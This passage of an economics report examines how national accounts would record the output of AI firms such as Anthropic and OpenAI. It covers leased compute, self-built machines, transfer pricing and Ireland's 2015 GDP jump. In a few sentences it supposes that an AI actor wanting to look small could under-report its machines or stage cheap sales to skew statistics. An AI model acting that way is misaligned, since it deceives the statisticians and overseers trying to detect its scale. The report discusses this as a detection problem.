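Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it earned in the third quarter. The suppliers named in its filing are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). National accountants credit the value added in running the chips to these suppliers, although Anthropic decides what the chips do.

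By a rough calculation, owning the computing it used would have raised Anthropic's value added for the quarter to about $12 billion, nearly four times the estimate for the company as it is, with no change in its customers, chips or models. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Spread over five years, the construction cost is $7.6 billion a year, so running costs are about 11% of the total annual cost. If Anthropic's costs had followed this pattern, it would have bought only about $1.1 billion of inputs for its data centres in the quarter, instead of the $9.9 billion it paid. The other $8.8 billion would have counted as its own value added.

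The multiple depends on how long the equipment lasts and how much profit the suppliers make. If the data centres lasted ten years, Anthropic's value added as an owner would be closer to $11 billion.

Net value added, which also subtracts depreciation, would avoid much of this distortion. An owner would have to deduct the $8.8 billion as its chips wore out, so its net value added would be about $3.1 billion, the same as the renter's. Net value added is a fair measure of what a company contributes after replacing its equipment, but it is incomplete as a measure of economic power. The two companies would look equally small, and neither figure would reflect the size of the data centres they controlled.

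Value added can also grow much more slowly than computing. Forlini gives Anthropic's second-quarter revenue as $11.6 billion and its compute costs as $5.6 billion, which leaves $6.0 billion. By the third quarter, compute spending had risen by about 76%, but revenue minus compute had risen by only 18%, to $7.1 billion. Spending exaggerates the increase in capacity, because $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term contracts, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, according to the filing. Price cuts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters, according to Nolan. This reduced value added by the same amount, even though Anthropic's models did no less work. The increase in computing is much clearer over a longer period. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023.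 It spent almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Who owns a leased data centre?

Anthropic has begun to reduce its dependence on the cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land and power and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them, though Forlini describes the programme as essentially Anthropic setting up its own data centres. The lease payments total $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest, an average of $6.3 billion a quarter.

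How these payments affect value added depends on the type of lease. National accountants treat an ordinary rental as a purchased input, so they would subtract the whole $6.3 billion from Anthropic's value added. But if the lease gives Anthropic most of the risks and benefits of owning the equipment, they treat Anthropic as the owner and the payments as instalments on a loan, and subtract nothing from gross value added. The two treatments differ by $6.3 billion a quarter, about twice Anthropic's estimated value added in the third quarter of 2026. Lawyers can write a contract to qualify for either treatment, which makes the figure easy to manipulate.

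The owners of the equipment may be hard to recognise as suppliers to one AI company. In the TPU deal that Epoch AI describes, a company created for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five data-centre projects will provide 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic's equipment. At one of them, Lake Mariner, companies set up by the developer TeraWulf own the buildings and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which charges Anthropic for the space and for operating services. Statisticians would divide the value added between TeraWulf's companies, Fluidstack, the chip-leasing company and Anthropic, in proportions set by their contracts. Anthropic does not own the other companies, so adding up its subsidiaries would miss their shares, and an investigator would have to read the leases to find them.

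Those contracts also give much earlier warning than value added does. Sacra reports that Anthropic had agreed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, most of it for compute and infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter. The national accounts do not record a promise to buy computing as a transaction, so none of this spending will appear there until the suppliers begin to deliver.

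## How is output valued when it is never sold?

Anthropic's customers pay for most of what its models do for them, so statisticians have a price to record. A robot that an AI actor builds and keeps, or software that its AI systems write for internal use, has no such price. National accountants call production for the producer's own use "own-account production", and they have to estimate its value to include it in GDP.

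### Market price first, cost second

Under the 2025 rules, statisticians should value own-account production at the market price of the same product. According to the United Nations' draft chapter on production, this only works if people buy and sell the product in large enough quantities to give a reliable price. For example, statisticians estimate the rent a tenant would pay for an owner-occupied home and add it to GDP. They similarly value a household's solar power at the tariff the household could get for feeding it into the grid.

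If there is no reliable price, statisticians use sum-of-costs valuation. They add up purchased inputs, pay, depreciation, rent on things like land, taxes on production minus subsidies, and a net return on the equipment and other assets used. The net return stands in for the profit a seller would have made. According to the draft chapter, most own-account construction will probably need this method, since a one-off project rarely has a close match on the market.

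Suppose an AI company builds 100 robots for its own factories, using $100 million of equipment.

| Cost of 100 robots | $ million |
|---|---|
| Parts, materials and electricity | 60 |
| Pay | 20 |
| Depreciation, at 12% of the equipment's value | 12 |
| Net return, at 8% of the equipment's value | 8 |
| **Total** | **100** |

If other companies sell an equivalent robot for $2 million, the market-price rule gives $200 million instead. After subtracting the $60 million of purchased inputs, the company's value added is $140 million at market prices but only $40 million at cost. Its contribution to GDP is therefore 3.5 times as large under the market-price rule.

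The 2008 edition of the rules allowed a return on capital when a company produced for its own use, but not when a government body did. The 2025 edition allows it for both, except, for practical reasons, on city parks and historical monuments. This change could matter if the AI actor is a state. Assuming a 4% return, a government that owned $10 billion of data centres and didn't charge for using them would add $400 million a year more to GDP than under the 2008 rule. The United Nations expects that applying the sum-of-costs method more consistently could noticeably change GDP. A jump in recorded government output around 2030 might therefore come from the new rule rather than from new capacity.

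### Work that never counts as output

Statisticians generally don't count goods and services as output when the establishment that makes them also uses them up. The draft chapter gives the example of a pottery that makes unglazed china and then glazes it. Only the glazed china counts as output, plus any china still unglazed at the end of the year.

The same applies to an AI company's internal bookkeeping, security monitoring and legal advice. Statisticians sometimes list such services separately, but this raises output and purchased inputs by the same amount and leaves value added unchanged. Suppose the company stops paying a law firm $10 million a year and gives the work to its own AI, which uses $1 million of purchased electricity. The law firm loses $10 million of output and the AI company's value added rises by $9 million, but the accounts don't show that the company's AI now does the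 law firm's work.

Deliveries between two establishments of one company, such as a power plant and a data centre, count as sales only if the receiving establishment takes responsibility for deciding how much it supplies to the market and at what price. Statisticians then value the goods at the price they would have fetched outside the company. If one AI system ran both sites as a single operation, it might be hard to say which site made those decisions.

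### Software, research and data

In-house software and research usually count as output because the national accounts treat them as investment. Companies seldom sell their internal code, so statisticians normally value it at cost, often by starting with programmers' pay and adding an allowance for other costs.

Valuing software at what it cost to produce is reasonable as long as people write the code. Suppose a lab pays programmers $50 million a year, and its AI then takes over the work for $5 million of computing. Even if the software is just as good, recorded investment falls by $45 million. If the statistical office counts only pay, recorded investment falls by the full $50 million. Coyle and Poquiz make a similar point about designs, films and other lasting works. AI can often produce these at almost no extra cost to the user, so their cost is a poor guide to their value.

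The 2025 rules value data at production cost plus a mark-up for the profit a company expects to make from them. Coyle and Poquiz point out that this is circular for training data, because the data become more valuable as the models trained on them improve.

If a company spends $1 billion training an AI model for itself, the accounts might record an asset worth slightly more than that, even if the company expects to earn $20 billion from it. The shortfall matters less if the company sells access to the model, because those sales enter GDP at market prices. But if the company only uses the model to develop better models, there may never be a sale that gives it a market price.

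### What happened with schools and hospitals

Most of what statisticians know about measuring unsold output comes from government services. State schools and hospitals charge users little or nothing, and national accountants traditionally assumed that the volume of their output equalled the volume of their inputs. As ab Iorwerth (2006) explains in *How to Measure Government Productivity*, this meant that measured productivity in government could not grow:

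productivity = output ÷ inputs = inputs ÷ inputs = 1

When output is measured by inputs, a hospital's measured output doesn't rise if it treats twice as many patients with the same staff and equipment. According to ab Iorwerth, services measured this way made up about 20% of GDP in both Canada and the UK.

The UK began to count outputs directly in 1998. Statisticians can count pupils instead of teachers, for example, and treatments instead of doctors. To combine different treatments, they weight each one by its cost. If a hospital spends 80% of its budget on hip replacements and 20% on scans, and does 10% more hip replacements and 20% more scans, its output rises by 12%:

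0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

In 2003 the head of the UK's statistical service asked the economist Tony Atkinson to review these methods. *The Atkinson review* (2005) recommended that statisticians measure government output as much like market output as possible, adjust it for quality, and check the resulting productivity figures against independent evidence. *Progress in implementing the Atkinson review recommendations* (2009) reports that the changes made by then had added an estimated 5.1 percentage points to the cumulative growth of government output between 1995 and 2005. Government services are about a fifth of the economy, so this added roughly one percentage point to GDP growth over the ten years.

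Counting outputs can also mislead. If doctors replace an £8,000 operation with an equally effective £1,000 drug, and statisticians treat the two as separate services, measured output falls even though patients are just as well off. AI could cause many such cases by making services much cheaper to provide.

The choice of method clearly affected measured GDP in 2020. When the pandemic closed British schools and hospitals postponed operations, the ONS recorded a large fall in the volume of education and health care, although most of the staff were still being paid. In countries that relied more on inputs to measure output, such as the United States, closing schools had much less effect on measured GDP. Suppose education is 5% of an economy and pupils receive 40% less teaching for a quarter. Measured GDP for that quarter falls by 2% if statisticians count lessons, but doesn't change if they count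 teachers.

The ONS first estimated that British GDP fell by 9.9% in 2020, one of the worst results among large economies. GDP at current prices fell much less, partly because the government was still paying for schools and hospitals. The method explains only part of the gap with other countries, since Britain also had long lockdowns and depended heavily on restaurants, travel and other face-to-face services. The ONS also had to make awkward judgements, such as how much a lesson at home was worth compared with one in a classroom.

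Partly because of the pandemic, the government asked for another review in 2023. The resulting report, the UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* (2025), attributes the difficulty of measuring public services to the lack of prices that would show their value to the public.

Despite these difficulties, British statisticians could get the number of pupils from school records. An AI actor might not publish how many machines it builds, in which case statisticians might have to estimate its output from its costs alone.

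### An actor that builds its own machines

Suppose an AI actor builds 100 machines for its own use in the starting year, at a cost of $1 million each, and doubles the number it builds every year. No similar machine is on sale, so statisticians value the machines at cost. In the table, unit cost falls each year by either 50% or 20%.

| Year | Machines built | Investment if unit cost halves, $ million | Investment if unit cost falls 20%, $ million |
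|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 160 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 | 256 |
| 3 | 800 | 100 | 410 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 100 | 655 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 100 | 1,049 |

The general formula is:

investment in year n = $100 million × (2r)ⁿ

Here r is each year's unit cost as a share of the previous year's. If r is 0.5, recorded investment stays flat for five years while the actor's yearly production of machines grows 32-fold, so an analyst looking only at investment would see no growth. The actor's total stock of machines also grows 32-fold if it was already doubling every year and few machines wear out.

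If r is 0.8, meaning that unit cost falls by 20% a year, recorded investment grows about 10.5-fold. Growth that large would be hard to miss in a company this size, although it is only about a third of the 32-fold growth in production. If unit cost fell by 60% a year instead, recorded investment would drop by about two-thirds despite the same growth in production.

Manufacturers of heavy machinery rarely, if ever, halve their unit costs every year. But the recorded cost of self-built machines could also fall for an accounting reason. Suppose building one machine takes $850,000 of purchased parts and a year's work by an existing machine. Statisticians charge for that work at 15% of the existing machine's value: 10% for depreciation and 5% for the return on capital. If old and new machines are worth the same amount, c, then:

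c = $850,000 + 0.15c = $1 million

Now the actor starts making half of the parts itself, which takes another six months of machine time. The formula becomes:

c = $425,000 + 0.225c ≈ $548,000

Recorded cost has fallen by 45%, even though each machine now takes more machine time to build. If the actor made all the parts itself and paid nothing to workers, landowners or the tax authority, the only solution would be c = 0. No statistical office would publish a value of zero for a working factory, but the example shows that sum-of-costs valuation ultimately depends on payments to outsiders, and an actor makes fewer of these as it becomes more self-sufficient.

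A higher return on capital could offset this. Machines that can copy themselves within a year or two might be worth far more to their owner than a 5% return implies. At a 50% return, the machine with half its parts made in-house would have a recorded cost of $4.25 million, almost eight times the earlier figure. But statisticians would probably use a rate typical of ordinary businesses, because they could not observe the profit on machines whose output nobody buys.

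### The wrong deflator

Adjusting for prices could correct the flat investment figure, but only with the right deflator. For unsold output, statisticians often have to use the prices of inputs, such as labor, steel and electricity. Coyle and Poquiz list this reliance on input costs among the weaknesses of traditional deflators for AI.

In the case where unit cost halves each year, the fall could come from the actor needing fewer inputs per machine. If input prices haven't changed, an index of them stays at 1, and the accounts would show no growth in volume after five years. The accounts used to show no growth in government productivity for the same reason.

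| Price index for year 5 | Value of index | Measured volume, $ million at year-0 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Input prices, unchanged | 1 | 100 |
| Prices of other companies' machines, falling 10% a year | 0.59 | 169 |
| Unit cost of the actor's own machine | 0.03125 | 3,200 |

An input-price index is more accurate when input prices fall. If they fell by 20% a year, and greater efficiency accounted for the rest of the decline in unit cost, measured volume would roughly triple, which is still less than a tenth of the true increase.

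The deflator that removes the error is a price index for the finished machine, with its specification held constant. When nobody sells the machine, its unit cost can serve as the price. This amounts to counting the machines and valuing each at its year-0 cost:

3,200 × $1 million = $3.2 billion

The result is the same when unit cost falls by 20% a year, because $1,049 million divided by an index of 0.328 is also $3.2 billion. If the machines improve, statisticians also have to adjust for quality.

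To build such an index, statisticians would need to know how many machines the actor had made and what each could do. They can easily collect input prices from other businesses, but this information may exist only in the actor's own records. An actor that wanted to look small could report fewer machines, and statisticians would have no customer invoices to check its report against. Even an honest count would correct only the volume figures, and recorded investment at current prices would still be $100 million.

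### AI at work inside OpenAI

AI companies already use a lot of their own output. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 a day of inference (running trained models), and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, AI agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than the human staff worked.

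OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), put the median at $2,400 a day, four times the figure from about three months earlier. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, estimated that the value of researchers' usage had recently grown even faster.

Both of OpenAI's dollar figures use API prices, the list prices that developers pay to run its models from their own software. Fortune (2026) described the $600 as "computing costs", but a list price also has to cover profit and other expenses, so OpenAI's own cost was probably lower. Many customers don't pay the list price. The software developer Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, worked out that 30 days of using OpenAI's coding tool would have cost him $980 at API prices, while he had paid $100 for a monthly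 subscription. He also found that large companies were now paying API prices, though he had assumed they got similar discounts.

The value of the median researcher's daily usage therefore depends heavily on the method. OpenAI has not published its cost per dollar of list-price usage, so the two cost figures below are assumptions.

| Method | Value of one day's usage |
|---|---|
| API price | $2,400 |
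| Cost, if 60% of the API price | $1,440 |
| Cost, if 25% of the API price | $600 |
| What Willison paid for the same amount of usage | about $245 |

For every 1,000 researchers who used the median amount on 250 working days, a year's use would be worth $600 million at API prices and $150 million under the lower cost assumption.

None of these amounts would appear as a separate item in the national accounts. AI that researchers use to develop new models is an input to research, and the accounts value in-house research at cost. The relevant amount is therefore what OpenAI spends on running the models, which statisticians would add to researchers' pay and other research costs. Because OpenAI rents most of its computing, much of this spending goes to cloud companies. Those purchases would increase recorded investment in research but add little to OpenAI's own value added.

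Some internal uses would leave even less trace. According to OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams set up to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. AI agents now seem to provide much of this help. The teams had never charged their colleagues for it, so the change removed no sales from the accounts.

Quantities show the growth more clearly than spending does, because they don't have to be adjusted for changes in price. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) counts output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. The median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens a month in June 2026 as in November 2025. If the cost per token had halved in that time, a 50-fold rise in tokens would have appeared as only a 25-fold rise in spending. Tokens are still an imperfect measure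 of work, since one model may need far more of them than another to do the same task.

### When there is no market price to use

Much of what AI companies use internally has a close equivalent on the market. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion, so statisticians have many sale prices to work with. Machines could also have a market equivalent. If another company sold identical machines at a steady $1 million each, the market-price rule would value the actor's fifth-year production at $3.2 billion, and recorded investment would show the full 32-fold increase.

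This argument works well for robots and other equipment, but less well for AI used in research. The market-price rule covers output for *final* use, which for a company means investment. The inference that OpenAI's researchers use is an input to that investment. Even with a perfect market price for inference, the accounts would record OpenAI's cost of providing it.

A company can also use a new model for its own research before releasing it to customers. Statisticians could use the price of an older model, but they would need to know how much better the new one was. If the company never released its new models, the comparison would become less reliable with each generation. Similarly, an AI actor might design machines that work only in its own factories, with no equivalent for sale anywhere.

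Market prices can become unreliable even when some sales continue. If outsiders buy 50 machines a year at $1 million each, that price is a poor guide to the value of another 3,200, because a seller would have to cut it sharply to find buyers for them all. If competition halved the market price every year, the machines' total value at that price would stay flat, as it does when they are valued at cost. Statisticians could then at least use the market price as a deflator.

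Statisticians can often find a suitable price for the output of an AI actor that still sells most of what it produces. This becomes harder once the actor builds much of its own capital, and if it hardly trades with outsiders, there may be no price at all. An actor between these extremes could lower the valuation of its machines by selling a few cheaply and presenting the sales as evidence of the market price. Statisticians would have to find out whether the buyers were independent or belonged to the same group as the actor.

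## What happened to the statistics when multinationals set their own internal prices?

Many of the sales multinationals make are between companies in the same group. *Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms* (Bernard, Jensen and Schott, 2006) reports that such sales made up about a third of the exports of multinationals operating in the United States in the 1990s. Statisticians normally record these sales at the transfer price on the invoice. Economists have studied the results for decades, so there is evidence of what happens to official figures when a large organisation sets some of its own prices.

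### One price in two countries

Suppose a multinational develops an AI model in Country A and sells access to it through a subsidiary in Country B. The subsidiary earns $100 million a year from outside customers in B and pays its parent a licence fee. The multinational pays wages of $20 million in A and $10 million in B, and buys nothing from outsiders.

| $ million | Licence fee of 80 | Licence fee of 30 |
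|---|---|---|
| Country A's exports | 80 | 30 |
| Value added in A | 80 | 30 |
| Profit in A | 60 | 10 |
| Value added in B | 20 | 70 |
| Profit in B | 10 | 60 |
| Group's total value added | 100 | 100 |
| Group's total profit | 70 | 70 |

Cutting the fee by $50 million moves $50 million of GDP from A to B and reduces A's exports by the same amount, even though the staff, the model and the customers have not moved. If A taxes profits at 25% and B at 10%, the group's tax bill falls from $16 million to $8.5 million.

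The group's total stays the same because outsiders still pay $100 million, but each statistical office measures only the part in its own country. Gross national income (GNI) should be more reliable than GDP here because it assigns income to the owners' country. If residents of A own the whole group, A's GNI before tax is $90 million with either fee. In Ireland, GNI was much less reliable than this example suggests.

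### The arm's-length rule

Tax authorities try to limit profit shifting by requiring an arm's-length price, the price two unrelated parties would have agreed on. For goods, the most common method is to look for a similar sale to an unrelated buyer. A company that sells the same copper to its own subsidiary and to unrelated buyers should charge both about the same.

This works for copper because one tonne is much like another and many unrelated buyers purchase it. Bernard and Weiner point out that when a good isn't uniform or lacks a working outside market, the arm's-length price is partly arbitrary, and in practice the company and the tax office negotiate it.

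An AI model is much harder to price than copper, because the group in the example has probably never licensed its model to an unrelated company on the same terms, and licences for other models cover products with different abilities. Fees of $80 million and $30 million might both be defensible. The group could also sell the model outright to its subsidiary before anyone knew how much the model would earn. If it charged $100 million and the model went on to earn $1 billion a year, an inspector who wanted to challenge the price would have to show that an independent buyer would have expected those earnings.

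A company whose advantage rests on one secret design would be unlikely to sell it to an outsider at any ordinary price. The arm's-length rule then requires the company to price a deal that unrelated parties probably would not have made.

### Prices inside and outside the group

Bernard and his co-authors had access to customs records of every American export shipment from 1993 to 2000, each marked as a sale to a related or an unrelated party. They compared the price a firm charged its own affiliates with the price the same firm charged outsiders for the same product, going to the same country, in the same month, by the same mode of transport. They measured the gap in logarithms:

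wedge = ln(price to outsiders) − ln(price to affiliates)

The average wedge was 0.43. The paper describes this as 43%, a common approximation that is rather loose for a gap this large. Since e^0.43 is about 1.54, outsiders typically paid 54% more than affiliates. For basic commodities the wedge was only 0.088, or about 9%. For differentiated goods, such as machinery with features particular to one maker, it was 0.667, so outsiders paid nearly twice as much.

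Tax explains some of this. A tax rate one percentage point lower in the destination country added about 0.006 to the wedge for differentiated goods. A rate 20 points lower would therefore add about 0.12 to an average wedge of 0.67, so most of the gap must have other causes. Outside customers might get guarantees or extra services that an affiliate doesn't need, and Bernard and colleagues warn that a gap does not in itself show that a firm did anything improper. But a low internal price reduces the exporting country's recorded exports and output whether the firm chose it to save tax or to simplify its bookkeeping.

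The economists estimated that the response to tax rates alone added $15 billion to the American trade deficit in goods in 2004. That was about 2% of the deficit, too little to notice in the headline figure.

Most of the shipments had no comparable price, which is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to correct such figures. Of more than 15 million sales to affiliates, about 4 million had a match, and these made up roughly a third of the value in 2000. The rest were goods that the firm hadn't sold to an outsider in the same country and month. An AI actor's most important internal deliveries would probably also have no matching outside sale.

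*Knocking on Tax Haven's Door* (Davies, Martin and colleagues, 2018), a study of French exporters, suggests that tax avoidance through internal prices is concentrated in a few tax havens. The researchers also compared internal prices with arm's-length ones, but they separated tax avoidance from "pricing to market", the ordinary practice of charging what customers in each country will bear. They found no evidence of tax avoidance once they left out sales to tax havens. Firms apparently didn't adjust their prices for countries where taxes were only slightly lower.

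In a summary of their work, Davies and colleagues estimated that internal prices diverged from outside prices by 11% and that France lost about 1% of its corporate tax revenue as a result. In an earlier version of the paper, they attributed most of the loss to the exports of 450 firms. An inspector could therefore find most of the problem by looking at a few hundred companies and a short list of destinations. But this depends on knowing that the firms shifted their prices for tax reasons, which makes tax havens an obvious place to look.

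### Looking at where the profits end up

Both studies examined goods that pass through customs. A licence for a patent or an AI model doesn't, so other economists have looked instead at where multinationals report their profits.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) uses the simplest method. It divides companies' pre-tax profits by the wages they paid, and compares foreign-owned firms with local ones in each tax haven. Across the havens in 2015, local firms made $34 of profit for every $100 of wages, which is normal for firms almost anywhere. Foreign firms made $277, and those in Ireland made about $800.

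The economists treated the excess as profit that the multinationals had moved in from elsewhere:

shifted profit = (foreign firms' ratio − local firms' ratio) × foreign firms' wages

On average, every $100 of wages in a tax haven came with $243 of shifted profit. The estimated worldwide total of shifted profit was $616 billion, or 36% of the $1.7 trillion that multinationals earned outside their home countries. A separate method, based on unusually large payments for services and interest between havens and other countries, gave $646 billion.

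Some of the excess profit of foreign firms in havens may be real, because they may own more machinery or do more research than local firms. Tørsløv and colleagues calculated that differences in the amount of capital could explain no more than a tenth of the excess. Changing all their assumptions at once moved their estimate down to $369 billion in one direction and up to $740 billion in the other.

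The range is more informative for individual countries. It runs from $84 billion to $118 billion for Ireland, but from $6 billion to $79 billion for the Netherlands. A ratio as extreme as Ireland's is strong evidence under almost any assumptions, but a moderately high ratio could be very weak evidence.

If multinationals had reported these profits where they earned them, recorded profits would have been about 20% higher in the high-tax countries of the European Union, 10% higher in the United States, and 55% lower in the tax havens. Because they reported them elsewhere, the statistics also understated output and net exports in the high-tax countries.

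The economists tried adding up the profits of each group's subsidiaries in Orbis, a large commercial database of company accounts, but could trace only 17% of multinationals' global profits. Apple reported worldwide profits of €55.3 billion in 2016, while its subsidiaries in the database showed a combined €2.0 billion. Some countries have no public register of companies, and others, including the United States, have registers without income figures.

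### The effect on American productivity

*Offshore Profit Shifting and Aggregate Measurement* (Guvenen, Mataloni and colleagues, 2022) corrected the American figures by dividing each multinational's worldwide profits among countries according to its payroll and its sales to outsiders in each, rather than where it reported the profits. Suppose a group earns $10 billion and reports only $3 billion of it in the United States, where it has 70% of its payroll and 50% of its outside sales. With equal weights, the American share is 60%, or $6 billion, so the method adds $3 billion to American output.

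For 1982 to 2016, this adjustment reassigned to the United States an average of 38% of the income that official statistics attributed to American direct investment abroad. It also reduced the measured trade deficit and raised measured productivity growth in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

Adding the missing output raised measured productivity because the American figures already included the hours worked to produce it. Profit shifting makes measured growth too low only while the shifting is increasing. If shifted profits rise from nothing to 1% of GDP over ten years, measured growth is about 0.1 percentage points a year too low. If they then stay at 1%, measured GDP remains too low but its growth rate is right again. Guvenen and colleagues found that shifting grew quickly until 2010 and has since waned.

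They estimated that American multinationals shifted $158 billion in profits out of the United States in 2015, or 0.9% of GDP, close to the $143 billion that Tørsløv and his co-authors found for all multinationals. An error of that size can go unnoticed for years in an economy as big as the American one, but in a small country it can outweigh everything else in the statistics.

### Ireland, July 2016

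On 12 July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. The previous estimate had been 7.8% (MerrionStreet, *Significant GNP increase in 2015*, 2016). Connolly (2017), a CSO statistician, recalls in *Global Production and Economic Globalization* that the journalists were "startled".

Spending and employment within Ireland had grown far less than GDP. The next day the CSO published a statement, *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), that set GDP beside some more ordinary indicators.

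| Ireland | Change from 2014 to 2015 |
|---|---|
| GDP, volume | +26.3% |
| Retail sales, volume | +8.2% |
| Consumer spending | +4.5% |
| Employment | +2.6% |
| Government spending on goods and services | +1.1% |

Taken together, the figures imply that output per worker jumped from about €101,000 to €124,000 in a single year.

According to the CSO's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions*, a few multinationals had moved entire balance sheets to Ireland. These consisted mostly of intellectual property and added €300 billion to the country's capital stock. Income from contract manufacturing, not the arrival of the property itself, added to GDP. In contract manufacturing, an Irish company pays a factory abroad to make goods that the Irish company owns from start to finish.

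Suppose an Irish subsidiary pays a factory in Asia €200 to make a device, including the parts, and sells it in Germany for €500. Under the ownership rule, the sale is an Irish export. If the subsidiary pays a sister company abroad €270 for the right to use the design, Irish value added is €500 − €200 − €270 = €30. If the group then moves the design to the Irish subsidiary, the subsidiary no longer pays the royalty, and Irish value added rises to €300.

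A transfer price had disappeared because the company that paid it now owned what it had been paying for. Ireland's trade surplus rose from €35 billion to €80 billion.

Connolly traces the timing partly to tax reform. Governments had been working through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, to make companies pay tax where they earned their income. Ireland was also closing loopholes, including one that let companies avoid being tax resident anywhere. Holding intellectual property gave an Irish subsidiary more substance, so the effort to bring profits closer to real activity helped produce a highly unusual growth figure.

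Ireland's 26 per cent GDP increase in 2015 was correct under the statistical rules. As with leased data centres, those rules treat whoever bears the risks and gets the rewards of owning an asset as its owner. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) concluded that decision-making and control seemed to have moved to Ireland along with the legal title to the property. GDP would have risen by the same amount if an independent Irish company had bought it. The OECD also says that statisticians who wanted to substitute better prices of their own would have to do so consistently for the whole world, using questionable assumptions and company data that the law forbids them to exchange.

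### How the distortion reached GNI

GNI rose by a quarter, from €165.9 billion to €207.2 billion. It should have stayed close to its old level, since most of the new profit belonged to foreign shareholders.

The reason is depreciation. GNI deducts foreign owners' profit only after depreciation, and €300 billion of intellectual property depreciates heavily every year. The income that covered this depreciation was not deducted, so it stayed in Irish GNI. According to the CSO, GDP rose by €67 billion that year, of which €27 billion was extra depreciation and €26 billion was extra income owed abroad. The remaining €14 billion was the increase in net national income, which excludes both.

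The distortion also affected the ratio of government debt to GDP, which fell from 104.5% to 76.9% in 2015 even though the debt itself barely changed. A reader who saw only the ratio would have thought that Ireland had solved a serious debt problem in a year.

### What the statisticians could not say

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, said the cause was "a limited number of big economic operators". It declined to give details of the companies, citing confidentiality (*Irish GDP revision*, 2016). Ireland's statistics office withheld some of its usual tables because readers could have used them to identify the companies. That October, its head told a committee of the Oireachtas (2016), Ireland's parliament, that the office could not discuss any individual company.

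Yet the office's Large Cases Unit dealt directly with the 75 largest companies and could also use their corporation-tax and trade records. In 2015 these companies accounted for about 70% of Ireland's industrial production and 60% of its goods exports. The office's staff were best placed to explain the figure, but they had a legal duty not to.

Journalists filled in some of the gaps from public sources. The Irish Times' *Handful of multinationals behind 26.3% growth in GDP* (2016) pointed to Apple, which had reportedly moved much of its intellectual property to Ireland, and to the aircraft-leasing company AerCap, which had moved most of its €39 billion of assets there. Neither the CSO nor Eurostat could confirm this account.

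The duty still applies. In July 2026 the CSO had to replace three tables of its latest annual accounts because it had released them "without sufficient data suppression", according to its *Information Note Annual National Accounts 2025* (2026).

### A second measure of national income

The CSO convened a group of experts, who recommended a new measure called modified gross national income, or GNI*. It is GNI minus the profits of companies that have moved only their legal headquarters to Ireland, and minus the depreciation on intellectual property from abroad and on leased aircraft. The table gives the figures for 2014 and 2015 as the CSO first published them, next to those for 2025 from its *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

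| € billion | 2014 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 194.5 | 262.0 | 602.4 |
| Net income owed abroad, and EU taxes and subsidies | −28.7 | −54.8 | −172.4 |
| GNI | 165.9 | 207.2 | 430.0 |
| Profits of relocated headquarters | −6.9 | −4.7 | −16.3 |
| Depreciation on intellectual property | −0.8 | −25.0 | −69.4 |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −3.8 | −4.6 | −10.3 |
| **GNI\*** | **154.5** | **172.9** | **334.0** |
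| GNI\* as a share of GDP | 79% | 66% | 55% |

GNI* rose by 12% in 2015, which is large but believable for a country recovering from a deep recession. Relative to GDP, GNI* later fell to about half in 2021 and 2022, then recovered a little. In 2025 Ireland's GDP was still 80% larger than its GNI*.

Irish GDP has also stayed erratic. In January 2026 The Irish Times' *Economy grows by almost 13% in GDP terms last year* (2026) reported the first estimate for 2025 and the "bulge" created by one drug company producing the ingredients of two weight-loss drugs in Ireland. In March the CSO (2026) put growth at 12.3%. By July the CSO's *Annual National Accounts Results for Year 2025 (ANA 2025)* (2026) had lowered that figure to 8.0% and revised the fall in GDP in the first quarter of 2026 from 12.1% to 7.0%. These swings also affect the euro zone's GDP, which includes Ireland's. That October the euro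 zone grew faster than forecasters had expected, and The Irish Times' *Ireland's economy drives faster-than-expected euro zone growth* (2026) warned that the Irish figure had skewed the result.

GNI* leaves out much of the multinationals' activity, so it works well for its purpose of measuring how big an economy the Irish government can tax and borrow against. For detecting an economic power, the useful number is the amount GNI* leaves out. A sudden widening of the gap between GDP and GNI* shows that something large has arrived, but it doesn't show who owns it.

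### How much could an investigator have learned?

The Irish episode is encouraging in one respect, because when a handful of companies rearranged their affairs, a headline statistic moved by far more than any boom could explain. But the quarterly estimates had missed the change, and the corrected figure came out more than six months after the end of the year. An actor that doubled its capacity every two months would have grown at least eightfold in that time.

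The figure also put the production in the wrong place. It showed a surge in Ireland, but the factories were in other countries, as were many of the engineers and customers.

The best clues were implausible ratios. Profits were eight times wages, and output per worker rose by 23% in a year without any new machines to account for it. Mismatches between countries' records can also be clues. Tørsløv and his co-authors found that the EU's six tax havens recorded over 30% more service exports to other EU countries than those countries recorded as imports from the havens. One likely reason is that companies in the havens sold digital subscriptions directly to households, which statistical offices survey less thoroughly than businesses.

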